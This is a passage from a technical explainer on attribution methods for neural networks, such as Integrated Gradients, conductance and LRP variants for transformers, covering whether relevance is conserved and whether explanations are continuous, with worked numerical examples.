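The small network outputs 12 at $x = 2$ and 2 at the zero baseline, so the scores at every layer should sum to 10. The hidden neuron stays off for the first sixth of the path, then rises to 5, and each unit adds 2 to the output, so its conductance is 5 × 2 = 10. The input's derivative is 0 for the first sixth of the path and 6 for the rest, so its Integrated Gradients score is 2 × 6 × 5/6 = 10. Both scores are 2 less than the network's output because they exclude the output at the baseline. Gradient × Input matched the full output of 12 at the input, but its total was only 10 at the hidden layer.

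Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the product of gradient and activation can badly overstate a neuron's importance. Their example is a neuron $y = x$ followed by $\mathrm{ReLU}(y - 1)$. They place the input just below 1, where the gradient is zero and the example fails, but it works just above 1. At $x = 1.1$ the output is 0.1 and the product is 1.1, eleven times the output. The excess of 1 is the bias gap again, because the product leaves out the bias of −1. Conductance gives 0.1, which matches the output.

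Their experiments on a large image classifier gave more mixed results. They removed filters (the detectors that produce feature maps) one at a time and compared the change in the class score with the score each method had given the filter. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient times activation and 0.79 for conductance. They consider this test biased toward gradient times activation, because removing one filter is itself a crude estimate of a gradient. In a second experiment, they picked each method's highest-scoring filters for a set of five classes and trained a new classifier on those filters alone. Averaged over four sets of classes, accuracy with five filters was 69% for conductance and 57% for gradient times activation, and with twenty filters it was 88% and 84%.

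Conductance was slow to compute at first, which limited the removal experiment to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a shortcut. The sum $\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\,\partial h/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which $h$ changes along the path, so

$$R_h = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\,\frac{dh}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

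This is Integrated Gradients computed on the hidden layer, along the curve that the hidden activations trace as the input moves in a straight line. Standard software can compute it directly. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies this version to a cross-encoder, a language model that reads a search query and a document together and scores how well they match.

### A correct total can hide a bad division

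Any of these methods could get its totals right and still credit the wrong inputs. LRP's flat rule, for example, deliberately ignores activations and weights and divides a neuron's relevance equally among the neurons that feed into it. Practitioners use it near the input to make heatmaps coarser. The rule conserves relevance exactly at every neuron, but applied at every layer of a fully connected network, it would give every input the same score. Such an equal split also satisfies continuity and implementation invariance.

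Serious methods can also divide the same output differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the first input, the smaller one. The Shapley-Shubik method, which switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over all orders, gives each input one half. Both methods are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one method's answer is "somewhat subjective". *When Explanations Lie* (2019) reports a more damaging problem with LRP, which is that it fails a sanity check passed by DeepLIFT, a baseline method that also aims for completeness.

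The objection is right about overall tests, but it is too strong against conservation at every neuron. Suppose a network has two separate branches, one reading $x_1$ and $x_2$ and ending in a neuron that contributes 5, the other reading $x_3$ and $x_4$ and ending in a neuron that contributes 7. The overall test and a test of layer totals both accept any four input scores that sum to 12, even if the first pair gets 9 and the second gets 3. But if each neuron must pass on exactly what it received, and the first branch's neuron received 5, then the scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ must sum to 5. The condition cannot check whether 5 was the right amount. The flat rule would give each branch 6, and the scores below could still satisfy conservation at every neuron.

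## Conservation in transformers

Exact conservation in a ReLU network depends on layers whose output doubles when their input doubles. In transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image classifiers, attention and layer normalization don't scale this way. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) ran the layer-wise test on one component at a time and found that these two are the main places where conservation fails for Gradient × Input. Most later propagation rules for transformers build on the repair they proposed or respond to it.

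### Attention and layer normalization

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are word fragments in a language model and small patches in an image model. Each token has a vector of activations, called its embedding, which the layers update. An attention head updates a token by averaging information from other tokens. At position $j$ it computes

$$y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\, x_i, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_{ij})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_{lj})},$$

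where $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and the attention weight $p_{ij}$ sets how much that token counts. The function on the right is the softmax. It turns the matching scores $q_{ij}$ into positive weights that sum to 1. To get a matching score, the head multiplies $x_i$ by one learned matrix (giving a key), multiplies the embedding $x'_j$ at the receiving position by another (giving a query), and takes their scaled dot product. So a token can influence the output in two ways, through the average and through the weights.

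Layer normalization (LayerNorm) takes a list of numbers, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\eta + \mathrm{Var}(x)}}.$$

The constant $\eta$, often around $10^{-6}$, prevents division by zero. A learned scale and shift usually follow, but they are an ordinary linear step.

### Normalization wipes out the total

Suppose a network normalizes two numbers and outputs twice the first result. If we ignore $\eta$, the input (3, 1), which has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, becomes (1, −1), and the output is 2. Gradient × Input gives both inputs a score of 0 because the derivatives are zero. A small change to either number scales the standard deviation and the first number's distance from the mean by the same factor, so the output stays at 2.

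With more inputs, the individual scores can be nonzero, but they still sum to zero. For example, the input (3, 3, 1, 1) becomes (1, 1, −1, −1), the output is again 2, and the scores are (3, −3, 0, 0).

Euler's theorem explains both cases. Multiplying the whole input by a constant leaves the output of a normalization layer unchanged, so the layer is homogeneous of degree zero, and the Gradient × Input total is the degree times the output. Ali and colleagues derive the exact factor for $\eta > 0$. They first rewrite Gradient × Input as a propagation rule, so that they can compare the totals on the two sides of any component:

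$$R(x_i) = x_i \sum_j \frac{R(y_j)}{y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

Subtracting the mean is linear and conserves relevance. Dividing by the standard deviation does not, because the derivative has one term for the number being divided and another for its effect on the standard deviation. The first term would conserve relevance by itself, and the second subtracts a fraction $\mathrm{Var}/(\eta + \mathrm{Var})$ of the total. What remains is

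$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\eta}{\eta + \mathrm{Var}(x)} \sum_j R(y_j).$$

With a variance of 1 and $\eta = 10^{-6}$, one millionth of the relevance passes through a normalization layer. Skip connections carry some of the signal around the normalization layers inside a network, but many transformers also normalize just before the output layer, and no skip connection bypasses that step.

### Attention adds a covariance

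For an attention head, Ali and colleagues follow the two ways in which a token can matter. The average itself is linear once the weights are known, so that path conserves relevance. The path through the weights adds something extra. Each matching score is linear in the token's embedding and linear in the receiving embedding, and each of these contributes the same amount:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j}, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}.$$

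The covariance is over tokens, weighted by the attention they receive at position $j$. It is zero if the matching scores are unrelated to the embeddings, but this is unlikely because the head computes the scores from the embeddings. Ali and colleagues state the formula for centred inputs, but it also holds for uncentred ones because both extra terms in their general derivation are already covariances.

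An attention head with two tokens and one-number embeddings shows the size of the effect. Let $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 0$, let the matching scores be $x_i x'$, and choose $x' \approx 0.549$ so that the attention weights are 3/4 and 1/4. The output is 1.5. Gradient × Input assigns 1.91 to $x_1$, 0 to $x_2$ and 0.41 to $x'$, for a total of 2.32. This total exceeds the output by 0.82, which is twice the covariance of 0.41 between the matching scores and the embeddings under the attention weights.

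A normalization layer therefore almost always shrinks the total, and an attention head can increase or decrease it. Ali and colleagues point out that in a network with many heads, some heads have too much influence on the explanation and others too little.

### Treating weights and statistics as constants

They treat the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants when computing the explanation. Both components then become linear, and LRP-0 divides the relevance in proportion to the contributions. In the normalization example, the output becomes $2(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2)) = x_1 - x_2$, so the scores are (3, −1), which sum to 2. In the attention example, $x_1$ gets the full 1.5 and $x'$ gets 0.

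To implement these rules, it is enough to mark the weights and standard deviations as constants in the code, so that no gradient flows through them, and then run Gradient × Input as usual. This took 0.012 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.017 for the unmodified version, because there is less gradient to compute. Later work calls the method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation.

Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the input scores with the output on two models, a text transformer that classified film reviews (SST-2) and a two-layer graph transformer that recognised handwritten digits (MNIST). With CP-LRP, the sums stayed close to the outputs, and the researchers attribute the remaining differences to biases. With Gradient × Input on the digits, the sums ran almost opposite to the outputs. The LayerNorm formula alone would shrink a total towards zero without reversing it, so the reversal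 presumably came from the attention heads or the biases.

They then measured faithfulness, or how well the scores predict the effect of adding or removing inputs. For text, they started from a sequence of placeholder tokens, restored the real tokens from the highest score to the lowest, and recorded the probability of the correct class along the way. A larger area under the probability curve indicates more faithful scores.

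| Dataset | Gradient × Input | Attention weights constant | Standard deviation constant | Both constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Tweets, emotions | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| BACE (molecules) | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.948 |

Holding both the attention weights and the normalization factors constant did best on all nine datasets. It also did best on a second test, which removed the tokens with the smallest absolute scores first. Most of the improvement came from the normalization layers. Holding only the attention weights constant made the result slightly worse on IMDB and BACE.

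These were the leading results of 2022, but the models were tiny by current standards. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes that the early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and not to the nonlinear activations in the fully connected blocks, where Gradient × Input can also lose relevance. The paper dates the first LRP implementation for a complete transformer to 2023.

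### Passing relevance through the softmax

When attention weights are treated as constants, queries and keys receive no relevance. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) assigns them relevance too, using one rule for the product of attention weights and embeddings and another for the softmax.

For a product, they divide the relevance equally among the factors. For two factors, this is the same as dividing the Gradient × Input scores by the degree. They show that Shapley values with a zero baseline, the scores that the Shapley-Shubik method computes, give the same equal split. (For three or more factors the answer depends on how the network groups them, which makes trouble for implementation invariance.)

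The softmax is harder. If all $N$ matching scores are zero, each weight is still $1/N$, so part of the output doesn't come from the inputs. Achtibat and colleagues treat this part as a hidden bias that takes its own share. Let $s_i$ be the softmax outputs and $R_i$ their relevance. Using the derivative $\partial s_j/\partial q_i = s_j(\delta_{ij} - s_i)$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, the rule becomes

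$$R(q_i) = q_i \Bigl(R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j\Bigr).$$

This is Gradient × Input applied to the softmax. For normalization layers, they pass each number's relevance through the division unchanged, which has the same effect as treating the standard deviation as constant.

In the two-token head, the equal split first divides the 1.5 between the embedding $x_1$ and its attention weight, giving each 0.75. Of the attention weight's 0.75, the softmax rule passes $1.099 \times (0.75 - 0.75 \times 0.75) \approx 0.21$ to the matching score, and the other 0.54 goes to the hidden bias. The matching score is the product of $x_1$ and $x'$, so each of them gets about 0.10.

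| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x'$ | Hidden bias | Input total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 1.91 | 0 | 0.41 | not counted | 2.32 |
| CP-LRP | 1.50 | 0 | 0 | none | 1.50 |
| AttnLRP | 0.85 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.96 |

AttnLRP conserves relevance here only if the bias is counted. Arras and colleagues say that its softmax step does not conserve the total between inputs and outputs, though they accept the comparison with a bias as a justification. But, as with the implicit biases in full-gradient explanations, a test that includes the hidden bias can never fail at this step. It is more informative to measure how much relevance the bias absorbs, which in this example is more than half of what reached the softmax. When one token gets nearly all the attention, the softmax output barely changes with its inputs, and the bias absorbs nearly everything. Inside an attention head, the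 half of the relevance that went to the embeddings still gets through.

Forcing the softmax to conserve relevance exactly gave much worse results. One earlier approach did this by dividing the hidden bias equally among the matching scores, and another by passing each weight's relevance straight to its own matching score. Both can give relevance to a matching score that is zero. The next step down divides by that score, with only a tiny ε to stabilise the division, so the relevance becomes enormous. In Achtibat and colleagues' example, a question about an Everest expedition, relevances ranged between about −4 and 4 with AttnLRP and CP-LRP but reached magnitudes of $10^{15}$ with both strict variants, whose heatmaps looked like random noise. Leaving out the bias avoids this problem but can flip the signs of the scores.

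To measure faithfulness, they removed tokens or patches both most relevant first and least relevant first, and computed the area between the two curves, where a larger area indicates greater faithfulness.

| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7B, IMDB | LLaMA 2-7B, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
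| CP-LRP with LRP-ε | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-γ | 6.06 | not run | not run |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, and the weighted version keeps only positive products of attention and gradient. The largest difference between CP-LRP and AttnLRP appeared on Mixtral 8x7B, a language model that also uses a softmax to route tokens among specialised subnetworks. On a question-answering test, the token ranked most relevant was inside the correct answer in 50% of cases with CP-LRP and 96% with AttnLRP. On Flan-T5-XL, which has only standard attention, the figures were 91% and 94%.

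Achtibat and colleagues also checked some of the hidden scores by intervening on the network. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", a small language model predicted "Arctic", and AttnLRP picked out a neuron in layer 17 that responded to texts about cold. After they switched that neuron off and strongly amplified another that responded to sweets, the model continued a similar prompt with treats from a candy store. This shows that the two neurons can steer the prediction, but it is much weaker evidence that the relevance scores had the right size.

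### Relevance that belongs to positions

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers need a separate signal for each token's position. Some models add a position vector $P_i$ to the token embedding $E_i$ at the start, and the first layer receives $z_i = E_i + P_i$. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, divide the relevance of this sum with LRP-ε, one component at a time:

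$$R(P_i) = P_i\, \frac{R(z_i)}{P_i + E_i + \epsilon}.$$

The paper proves that other methods lose relevance by showing that the embedding and position shares together make up $R(z_i)$, so a heatmap of only the embeddings misses the position shares. In three sizes of DeiT, an image transformer, positions received 16.75%, 22.39% and 9.22% of the total relevance.

How serious this is depends on what counts as an input. Ali and colleagues took the sums $z_i$ as their inputs, so their totals already included the positions, but their scores didn't separate a token's identity from its position.

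Many language models, including LLaMA, use rotary encoding instead. It adds no position vector at the input but rotates each query and key in every layer by an angle that depends on the token's position. AttnLRP treats these rotations as fixed and passes all the relevance to the queries and keys. Bakish and colleagues treat them as factors in a product, so a rotation gets half the relevance of the rotated query plus half that of the rotated key. They collect these shares separately in each layer and prove that the shares from all layers and the embeddings add up to the output. The proof assumes that the underlying rules conserve relevance, but the softmax rule they use does so only if the total includes the relevance of its hidden bias.

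They also construct a tiny attention layer whose output depends only on positions, and call existing methods unfaithful for giving both tokens a score of zero. That seems too harsh, because the function doesn't depend on what the tokens are, and the widely used null-feature axiom requires a score of zero for such inputs. The zeros are wrong only if a token's score is supposed to include the effect of its position.

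The final heatmap doesn't conserve relevance either, because Bakish and colleagues add up only the positive parts of the scores. On LLaMA 2-7B with film reviews, the area under the restoration curve was 0.796 with their method, compared with 0.779 with AttnLRP. It dropped to 0.759, below AttnLRP, without the separate collection in each layer, which they say relies on keeping only positive contributions. So the improvement seems to come more from how they combined the scores than from accounting for the missing relevance. Position scores alone reached 0.771, which suggests that they carry information about which tokens matter.

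On images, the new method kept accuracy higher than AttnLRP in all three sizes of DeiT when the least relevant patches were removed first, but it did worse in half of the comparisons when the most relevant patches were removed first.

### Image models that change resolution

AttnLRP's rules cover transformers in which every token can attend to every other and the number of tokens stays the same. Many image transformers work differently. Swin, for example, restricts attention to small windows that shift between layers, and merges neighbouring patches as the resolution drops. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) applied AttnLRP to such models, using raw gradients wherever AttnLRP had no rule. In five of them, the total relevance either collapsed to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times over. They trace the collapse to normalization layers, as the 2022 formula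 would predict.

The heatmaps still looked good. The usual localization test, the Pointing Game, can miss this failure because it only checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object, and scores that sum to zero still have a maximum. An overall test of conservation would have detected the failure, and a layer-wise test could also have shown where it occurred.

HiLRP breaks every model down into the same four kinds of operation, so it does not need new rules for each model. The first kind is linear maps, which divide relevance among their inputs in proportion to each input's contribution. The second is products of two input-dependent quantities, such as attention weights and embeddings, and the third is normalizations and gates. The fourth only rearranges numbers, as when a model cuts an image into windows, and the relevance moves with the numbers. If every operation conserves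 total relevance, so does any chain of them.

Reducing the resolution needs no special theory, because merging four patches means joining their embeddings into one long list, possibly normalizing it, and multiplying it by a matrix. Nishankar and colleagues use the z+ rule for this step. If four patches contribute 4, 2, −1 and 0 to a merged neuron with a relevance of 5, they receive 3.33, 1.67, 0 and 0, which add up to 5. For attention, they go back to CP-LRP's rule, although the rest of the method builds on AttnLRP. They prove conservation and report that it holds to machine precision.

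On EfficientViT, a model with an unusual linear form of attention, HiLRP's highest-scoring pixel hit the object in 97% of images, against 55% for competing methods. Nishankar and colleagues themselves warn against relying on this test, because on datasets with large, centred objects, a fixed blob in the middle of the image scores extremely well whatever the image shows. In their comparison of 14 methods on 10 models, a common removal-based measure was no better than noise, apparently because modern image transformers tolerate masking well. The team prefers to check conservation, agreement with sampled Shapley values, and the share of relevance on the object. The four operations do not fully cover MobileViT's global normalization, which needs an extension, or networks that mix tokens by a recurrence instead of attention, which need a fifth rule.

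### Does a better total mean a better explanation?

Conservation and faithfulness improved together in the 2022 experiments, but the digit classifier shows that the connection is loose. Gradient × Input's totals moved in almost the opposite direction to the outputs, yet its faithfulness was 0.942, close to CP-LRP's 0.948. The restoration test, like pixel deletion, depends on the ranking of the inputs, and adding the same constant to every score can produce any total without changing the ranking.

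The 2024 results are further evidence that conserving relevance does not by itself make a method more faithful. AttnLRP lets the softmax absorb relevance and CP-LRP does not, yet AttnLRP was more faithful on every model. Gradient-weighted attention rollout, which failed a conservation check by Ali and colleagues, scored 9.79 for faithfulness on Wikipedia, compared with 7.85 for CP-LRP. On the vision transformer, replacing LRP-ε with LRP-γ in CP-LRP raised faithfulness from 2.53 to 6.06, a much larger gain than switching from there to AttnLRP. Both versions of CP-LRP are designed to conserve relevance, and LRP-γ mainly changes how a neuron's relevance is divided among its inputs.

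Checking conservation was still useful where it exposed a specific fault. A normalization layer that passes on only a millionth of the relevance leaves later steps with almost nothing to divide, and repairing it helped on all nine of the 2022 datasets. But once the totals are roughly right, these experiments give little reason to expect that making them exact will improve the explanation, and doing so with the strict softmax rules can ruin it.

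### The original network or a simplified one?

Treating part of a network as constant replaces the network with a simpler one that gives the same output at this input. Arras and colleagues acknowledge this when they compare CP-LRP and AttnLRP with ALTI-Logit, which also divides a language model's logit among its parts. They note that gradient methods avoid this simplification but explain the logit's derivative instead of the logit.

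| Method | Attention weights | Standard deviation | Parts of the logit that no input token receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | constant | constant | biases |
| AttnLRP | receive relevance | constant | biases, softmax |
| ALTI-Logit | constant | constant | biases, fully connected blocks |

ALTI-Logit scores each fully connected block but doesn't trace those scores back to the tokens, so its token scores sum to the logit only when the block scores are added to them. Arras and colleagues also suggest a simple way to check an LRP implementation: set all biases to zero and see whether the token scores sum to the logit.

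In the normalization example, CP-LRP's scores of (3, −1) exactly describe the simplified function $x_1 - x_2$, because setting $x_1$ to zero lowers that function by 3 and setting $x_2$ to zero raises it by 1. But the original network outputs 2 whenever the first input is larger and −2 whenever it is smaller, so setting $x_1$ to zero lowers its output by 4 and setting $x_2$ to zero changes nothing. Gradient × Input's scores of (0, 0) correctly indicate that small changes to the inputs don't affect the original network's output, but they are badly wrong about the effect of removing $x_1$.

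Integrated Gradients works on the original network, and with a zero baseline and $\eta = 10^{-6}$ it also gives (3, −1), which is some support for CP-LRP's answer. But the two methods disagree on the input (3, 3, 1, 1), where CP-LRP gives (4.5, −1.5, −0.5, −0.5) and Integrated Gradients gives about (24.3, −21.3, −0.5, −0.5). Both sets of scores sum to 2. The large Integrated Gradients scores come from a short stretch of the path near the baseline, where the normalization is very steep. Sampling the path at 20 evenly spaced points misses this stretch, and in the two-input example the scores then sum to about 0.001 instead of 2. With 300 points they sum to about 0.2. Achtibat and colleagues used 20 points, which may partly explain why Integrated Gradients did poorly in their comparison.

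Treating attention weights as constant causes a different kind of error. In the two-token head, setting $x'$ to zero makes the weights equal and lowers the output from 1.5 to 1. CP-LRP gives $x'$ a score of 0, AttnLRP gives it 0.10 and Gradient × Input gives it 0.41, all below the actual drop of 0.5. For $x_1$, the drop is 1.5, which CP-LRP matches and AttnLRP understates at 0.85. CP-LRP explains what the head copied, given its attention weights. Explaining the weights themselves requires scores for the queries and keys, which only a method that propagates through the softmax can provide.

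## Continuity: do similar inputs get similar explanations?

Continuity requires that a small change in the input change the explanation only a little, so testing it takes at least two inputs, whereas conservation can be tested on one. If two scans of a patient, taken a second apart, lead to the same diagnosis but very different heatmaps, a doctor has good reason to distrust the heatmaps, even if each one satisfies conservation.

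Montavon and colleagues measure continuity by the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input:

$$\max_{x \neq x'} \frac{\lVert R(x) - R(x') \rVert_1}{\lVert x - x' \rVert_2}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the absolute differences between the scores, and the denominator is the Euclidean distance between the inputs. If the explanation jumps somewhere, the ratio has no finite maximum, because inputs on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close together. The measure assumes that the network's output is continuous, which is true of any ReLU network.

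Nobody can check every pair of inputs, so the largest ratio found in practice is only a lower bound on the true maximum. The ratio also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying the network's output by ten multiplies Gradient × Input and LRP scores by ten, which makes the ratio ten times larger too.

Conservation sets a lower bound on the ratio. If the scores add up to the output, their total change must be at least as large as the change in the output. The explanation of a steep function must therefore also be steep, and only the variation beyond this bound counts against a method.

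### Two nearby points on the max network

Montavon and colleagues illustrate the problem with the max network. The inputs (2.01, 2) and (2, 2.01) are about 0.014 apart, and both give an output of 2.01. Gradient × Input assigns the whole output to the larger coordinate, so its scores jump from (2.01, 0) to (0, 2.01). The total change is 4.02, about 284 times the distance between the inputs. The z+ rule's scores move from (1.01, 1) to (1, 1.01), a total change of about 1.4 times that distance.

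Both methods give the hidden units $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ scores of 0.005, 0 and 2.005 at one point and 0, 0.005 and 2.005 at the other, so the ratio at the hidden layer is only about 0.7. The jump must therefore arise in the last backward step, where Gradient × Input turns a change of 0.01 in the hidden scores into a change of 4.02 in the input scores, a factor of 402, while the z+ rule only doubles the change.

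LRP-0, which gives the same scores as Gradient × Input, shows where the factor of 402 comes from. At (2.01, 2), neuron $h_1$ receives +2.01 from $x_1$ and −2 from $x_2$, which nearly cancel. LRP-0 divides each contribution by their sum, 0.01, so $x_1$ gets 201 times the neuron's score and $x_2$ gets −200 times. A neuron with a score of 0.005 therefore passes down 1.005 and −1. At the other point, $h_1$ is off and $h_2$ passes down the same amounts with the inputs swapped. The z+ rule gives the 0.005 to the larger input.

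The table compares several rules, applied only in the last step. Every rule except LRP-ε treats the upper step the same way. The scores at (2, 2.01) are the same with the inputs swapped.

| Method | Scores at (2.01, 2) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input, LRP-0 | 2.01, 0 | 284 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.001 | 1.92, 0.09 | 258 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 0.81, 0.79 | 3.4 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.1 | 1.06, 0.95 | 14.8 |
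| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 1.01, 1.00 | 2.8 |
| z+ rule | 1.01, 1.00 | 1.4 |

The ratio of 284 for Gradient × Input depends on the gap between the two inputs, and reducing that gap from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the ratio to about 2,830. For the z+ rule, no pair of non-negative inputs gives a ratio above $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. LRP-ε is also continuous, but with a small ε its scores still change steeply near the diagonal, where $x_1 = x_2$. A large ε makes the change gentle but absorbs a fifth of the relevance.

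### Integrated Gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline has the same jump, even though it averages gradients along a path. The max network has no biases, so Integrated Gradients gives the same scores as Gradient × Input, and the ratio is again 284.

A different baseline can remove the jump. With a baseline of (1, 0), the path to (2.01, 2) stays on the side where $x_1$ is larger, and the scores are (1.01, 0). The path to (2, 2.01) crosses the diagonal just before its end, so $x_2$ gets credit only for the last 1% of the path. The scores there are about (0.99, 0.02), and the ratio is 2.8. But this baseline favours $x_1$. At (2, 2), it gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0.

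In general, Integrated Gradients is continuous unless part of the path runs along a boundary between linear regions. Most boundaries miss the origin in a network with biases, but all of them pass through it when the biases are removed, which makes zero the worst baseline for continuity. Removing the biases therefore makes Gradient × Input conserve exactly but can make Integrated Gradients discontinuous.

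### Why depth makes it worse

The max network has one boundary, and most inputs are far from it. Deep networks can have enormous numbers of them. A small example shows how they multiply. The function

$$T(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the second. Feeding its output into another copy gives two peaks, and each further copy doubles their number. A stack of ten copies has 1,024 linear pieces, each about 0.001 wide, with slopes of 1,024 and −1,024 in turn. Just below $x = 0.5$, Gradient × Input gives the only input a score of about −512, and just above it a score of about 512. The output never leaves the range from 0 to 1.

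The z+ rule gives the input a score equal to the output, because there is only one input and the rule ignores the negative bias. This score is continuous, but it rises and falls with a slope of 1,024. No method that conserves the output could give a less steep score, because the function itself is that steep.

Trained networks are less regular than this, but Montavon and colleagues say that the number of linear regions also tends to grow very quickly with depth in these networks, making the gradient strongly discontinuous and uninformative. This is the shattered gradients problem, which David Balduzzi and colleagues described in 2017. They found that in plain, randomly initialised networks, the correlation between gradients at nearby inputs decays exponentially with depth, and that skip connections slow the decay considerably.

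Montavon and colleagues also tested continuity on a convolutional network that recognised handwritten digits. They moved an image of a 2 slowly from left to right and added up the scores in each quarter of the image. The network's output changed smoothly, as did the scores from LRP-α2β1, a relative of the z+ rule that also passes down negative relevance. The scores from sensitivity analysis, which are squared derivatives, fluctuated strongly. Adding up the scores by quarter matters because a perfect heatmap should move with the digit, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison would count that movement as instability.

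### How LRP-γ and mixed rules reduce the jumps

LRP-γ reduces discontinuity by preventing the denominator from approaching zero. Consider an active ReLU neuron, and let $P$ be the sum of its positive contributions and $N$ the size of its negative ones, counting the bias as a contributor. Since the neuron is active, $P > N$. LRP-0 divides the score in proportion to contributions whose sizes add up to $P + N$ and whose signed sum is $P - N$. The absolute amounts it passes down therefore total $(P+N)/(P-N)$ times the neuron's score, which grows without limit as the contributions approach cancellation. For LRP-γ, the corresponding factor is

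$$\frac{(1+\gamma)P + N}{(1+\gamma)P - N} < 1 + \frac{2}{\gamma}.$$

A neuron passes down at most three times its own score in absolute terms when γ = 1, and at most 21 times when γ = 0.1. As γ grows, this limit falls toward 1, the value for the z+ rule. A neuron that has only just switched on has a score near zero, so it can no longer change the explanation much.

Practitioners usually apply such rules only in the lower layers. On the max network, using LRP-0 in the upper step and the z+ rule in the lower one gives the smooth scores of the z+ rule, while the reverse order gives the full jump. A mixed rule is therefore only as continuous as its least continuous step, which a layer-wise test can identify. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), who were the first to quantify the benefit of choosing LRP rules by layer, found that it improved how well heatmaps located objects and distinguished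 between classes. Their finding did not cover continuity, so the case for using mixed rules to remedy jumps rests mainly on the argument about denominators.

Averaging the explanation over many slightly noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does for gradients, can make any method more continuous. On the max network, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each input would lower Gradient × Input's ratio at the two nearby points from 284 to about 17. The noisy copies fall on both sides of the diagonal in almost equal numbers, so the average gives each input roughly half the output. Averaging requires many backward passes, though, and the scores now add up to the network's average output over the noisy copies, which is 2.06 instead of 2.01.

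### How large can the scores get?

The number of copies one needs depends on how widely the scores can vary, and Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, derive limits on that. They write LRP's backward pass as a product of matrices, one per layer, in which each entry is the share of an upper neuron's relevance that goes to a lower neuron. Backpropagation has the same structure, with the layer's derivatives in place of the shares. The size of the gradient is therefore at most

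$$L^{\,n-1}\, \lVert W^{(n)} \rVert_2 \cdots \lVert W^{(1)} \rVert_2,$$

where $n$ is the number of layers, $W^{(l)}$ the weight matrix of layer $l$, and $L$ the steepest slope of the activation function (1 for ReLU). Large weights in a few layers can make this product huge.

The corresponding limits for LRP-β don't depend on the weights. This rule distributes $1+\beta$ times a neuron's relevance among its positive contributors and $-\beta$ times among its negative ones, so β = 0 is the z+ rule and β = 1 is LRP-α2β1. A single layer with $m$ outputs can stretch the list of scores by at most a factor of $\sqrt{m}\sqrt{(1+\beta)^2 + \beta^2}$. Multiplying these factors over many wide layers still gives a very large number, so Binder and colleagues also bound the scores directly. If the relevance at the output is 1, every score under the z+ rule lies between 0 and 1 at every layer, because each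 neuron divides its relevance into non-negative shares that add up to the whole.

For β = 1 the guarantee is much weaker, with a range of $3 \cdot 4^{n-1}$, or 786,432 for ten layers. For LRP-γ, Binder and colleagues need γ to exceed 1 and to be large enough that

$$\gamma^{-1/2} N < P$$

at every neuron with positive contributions. An active ReLU neuron without a bias always satisfies this, since its positive contributions already outweigh its negative ones. With γ = 100 and ten layers, their formula gives a range of about 1,600. It must be far from tight, because it approaches 512 as γ grows, while the rule itself approaches the z+ rule, whose range is 1.

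With a range of 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that 185 copies are enough to bring the average score of any one pixel within 0.1 of its true mean with 95% probability. An error of 0.1 is still large, because the scores of all the pixels add up to only 1. The bound also requires the relevance to start at 1, but LRP normally starts from the logit, which depends on the weights.

Scores can be bounded without being continuous. For example, a rule that passes each neuron's relevance entirely to its largest positive contributor has non-negative shares that add up to 1, so it satisfies the same bound as the z+ rule. On the max network, however, it gives (2.01, 0) at one of the nearby points and (0, 2.01) at the other, as Gradient × Input does. A proof of continuity would have to show how the shares change with the input, which these bounds don't address. Independence from the weights may also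 be a drawback, because the z+ rule can be insensitive to what the network's upper layers have learned. *When Explanations Lie* examines this failure.

### Averaged heatmaps on real networks

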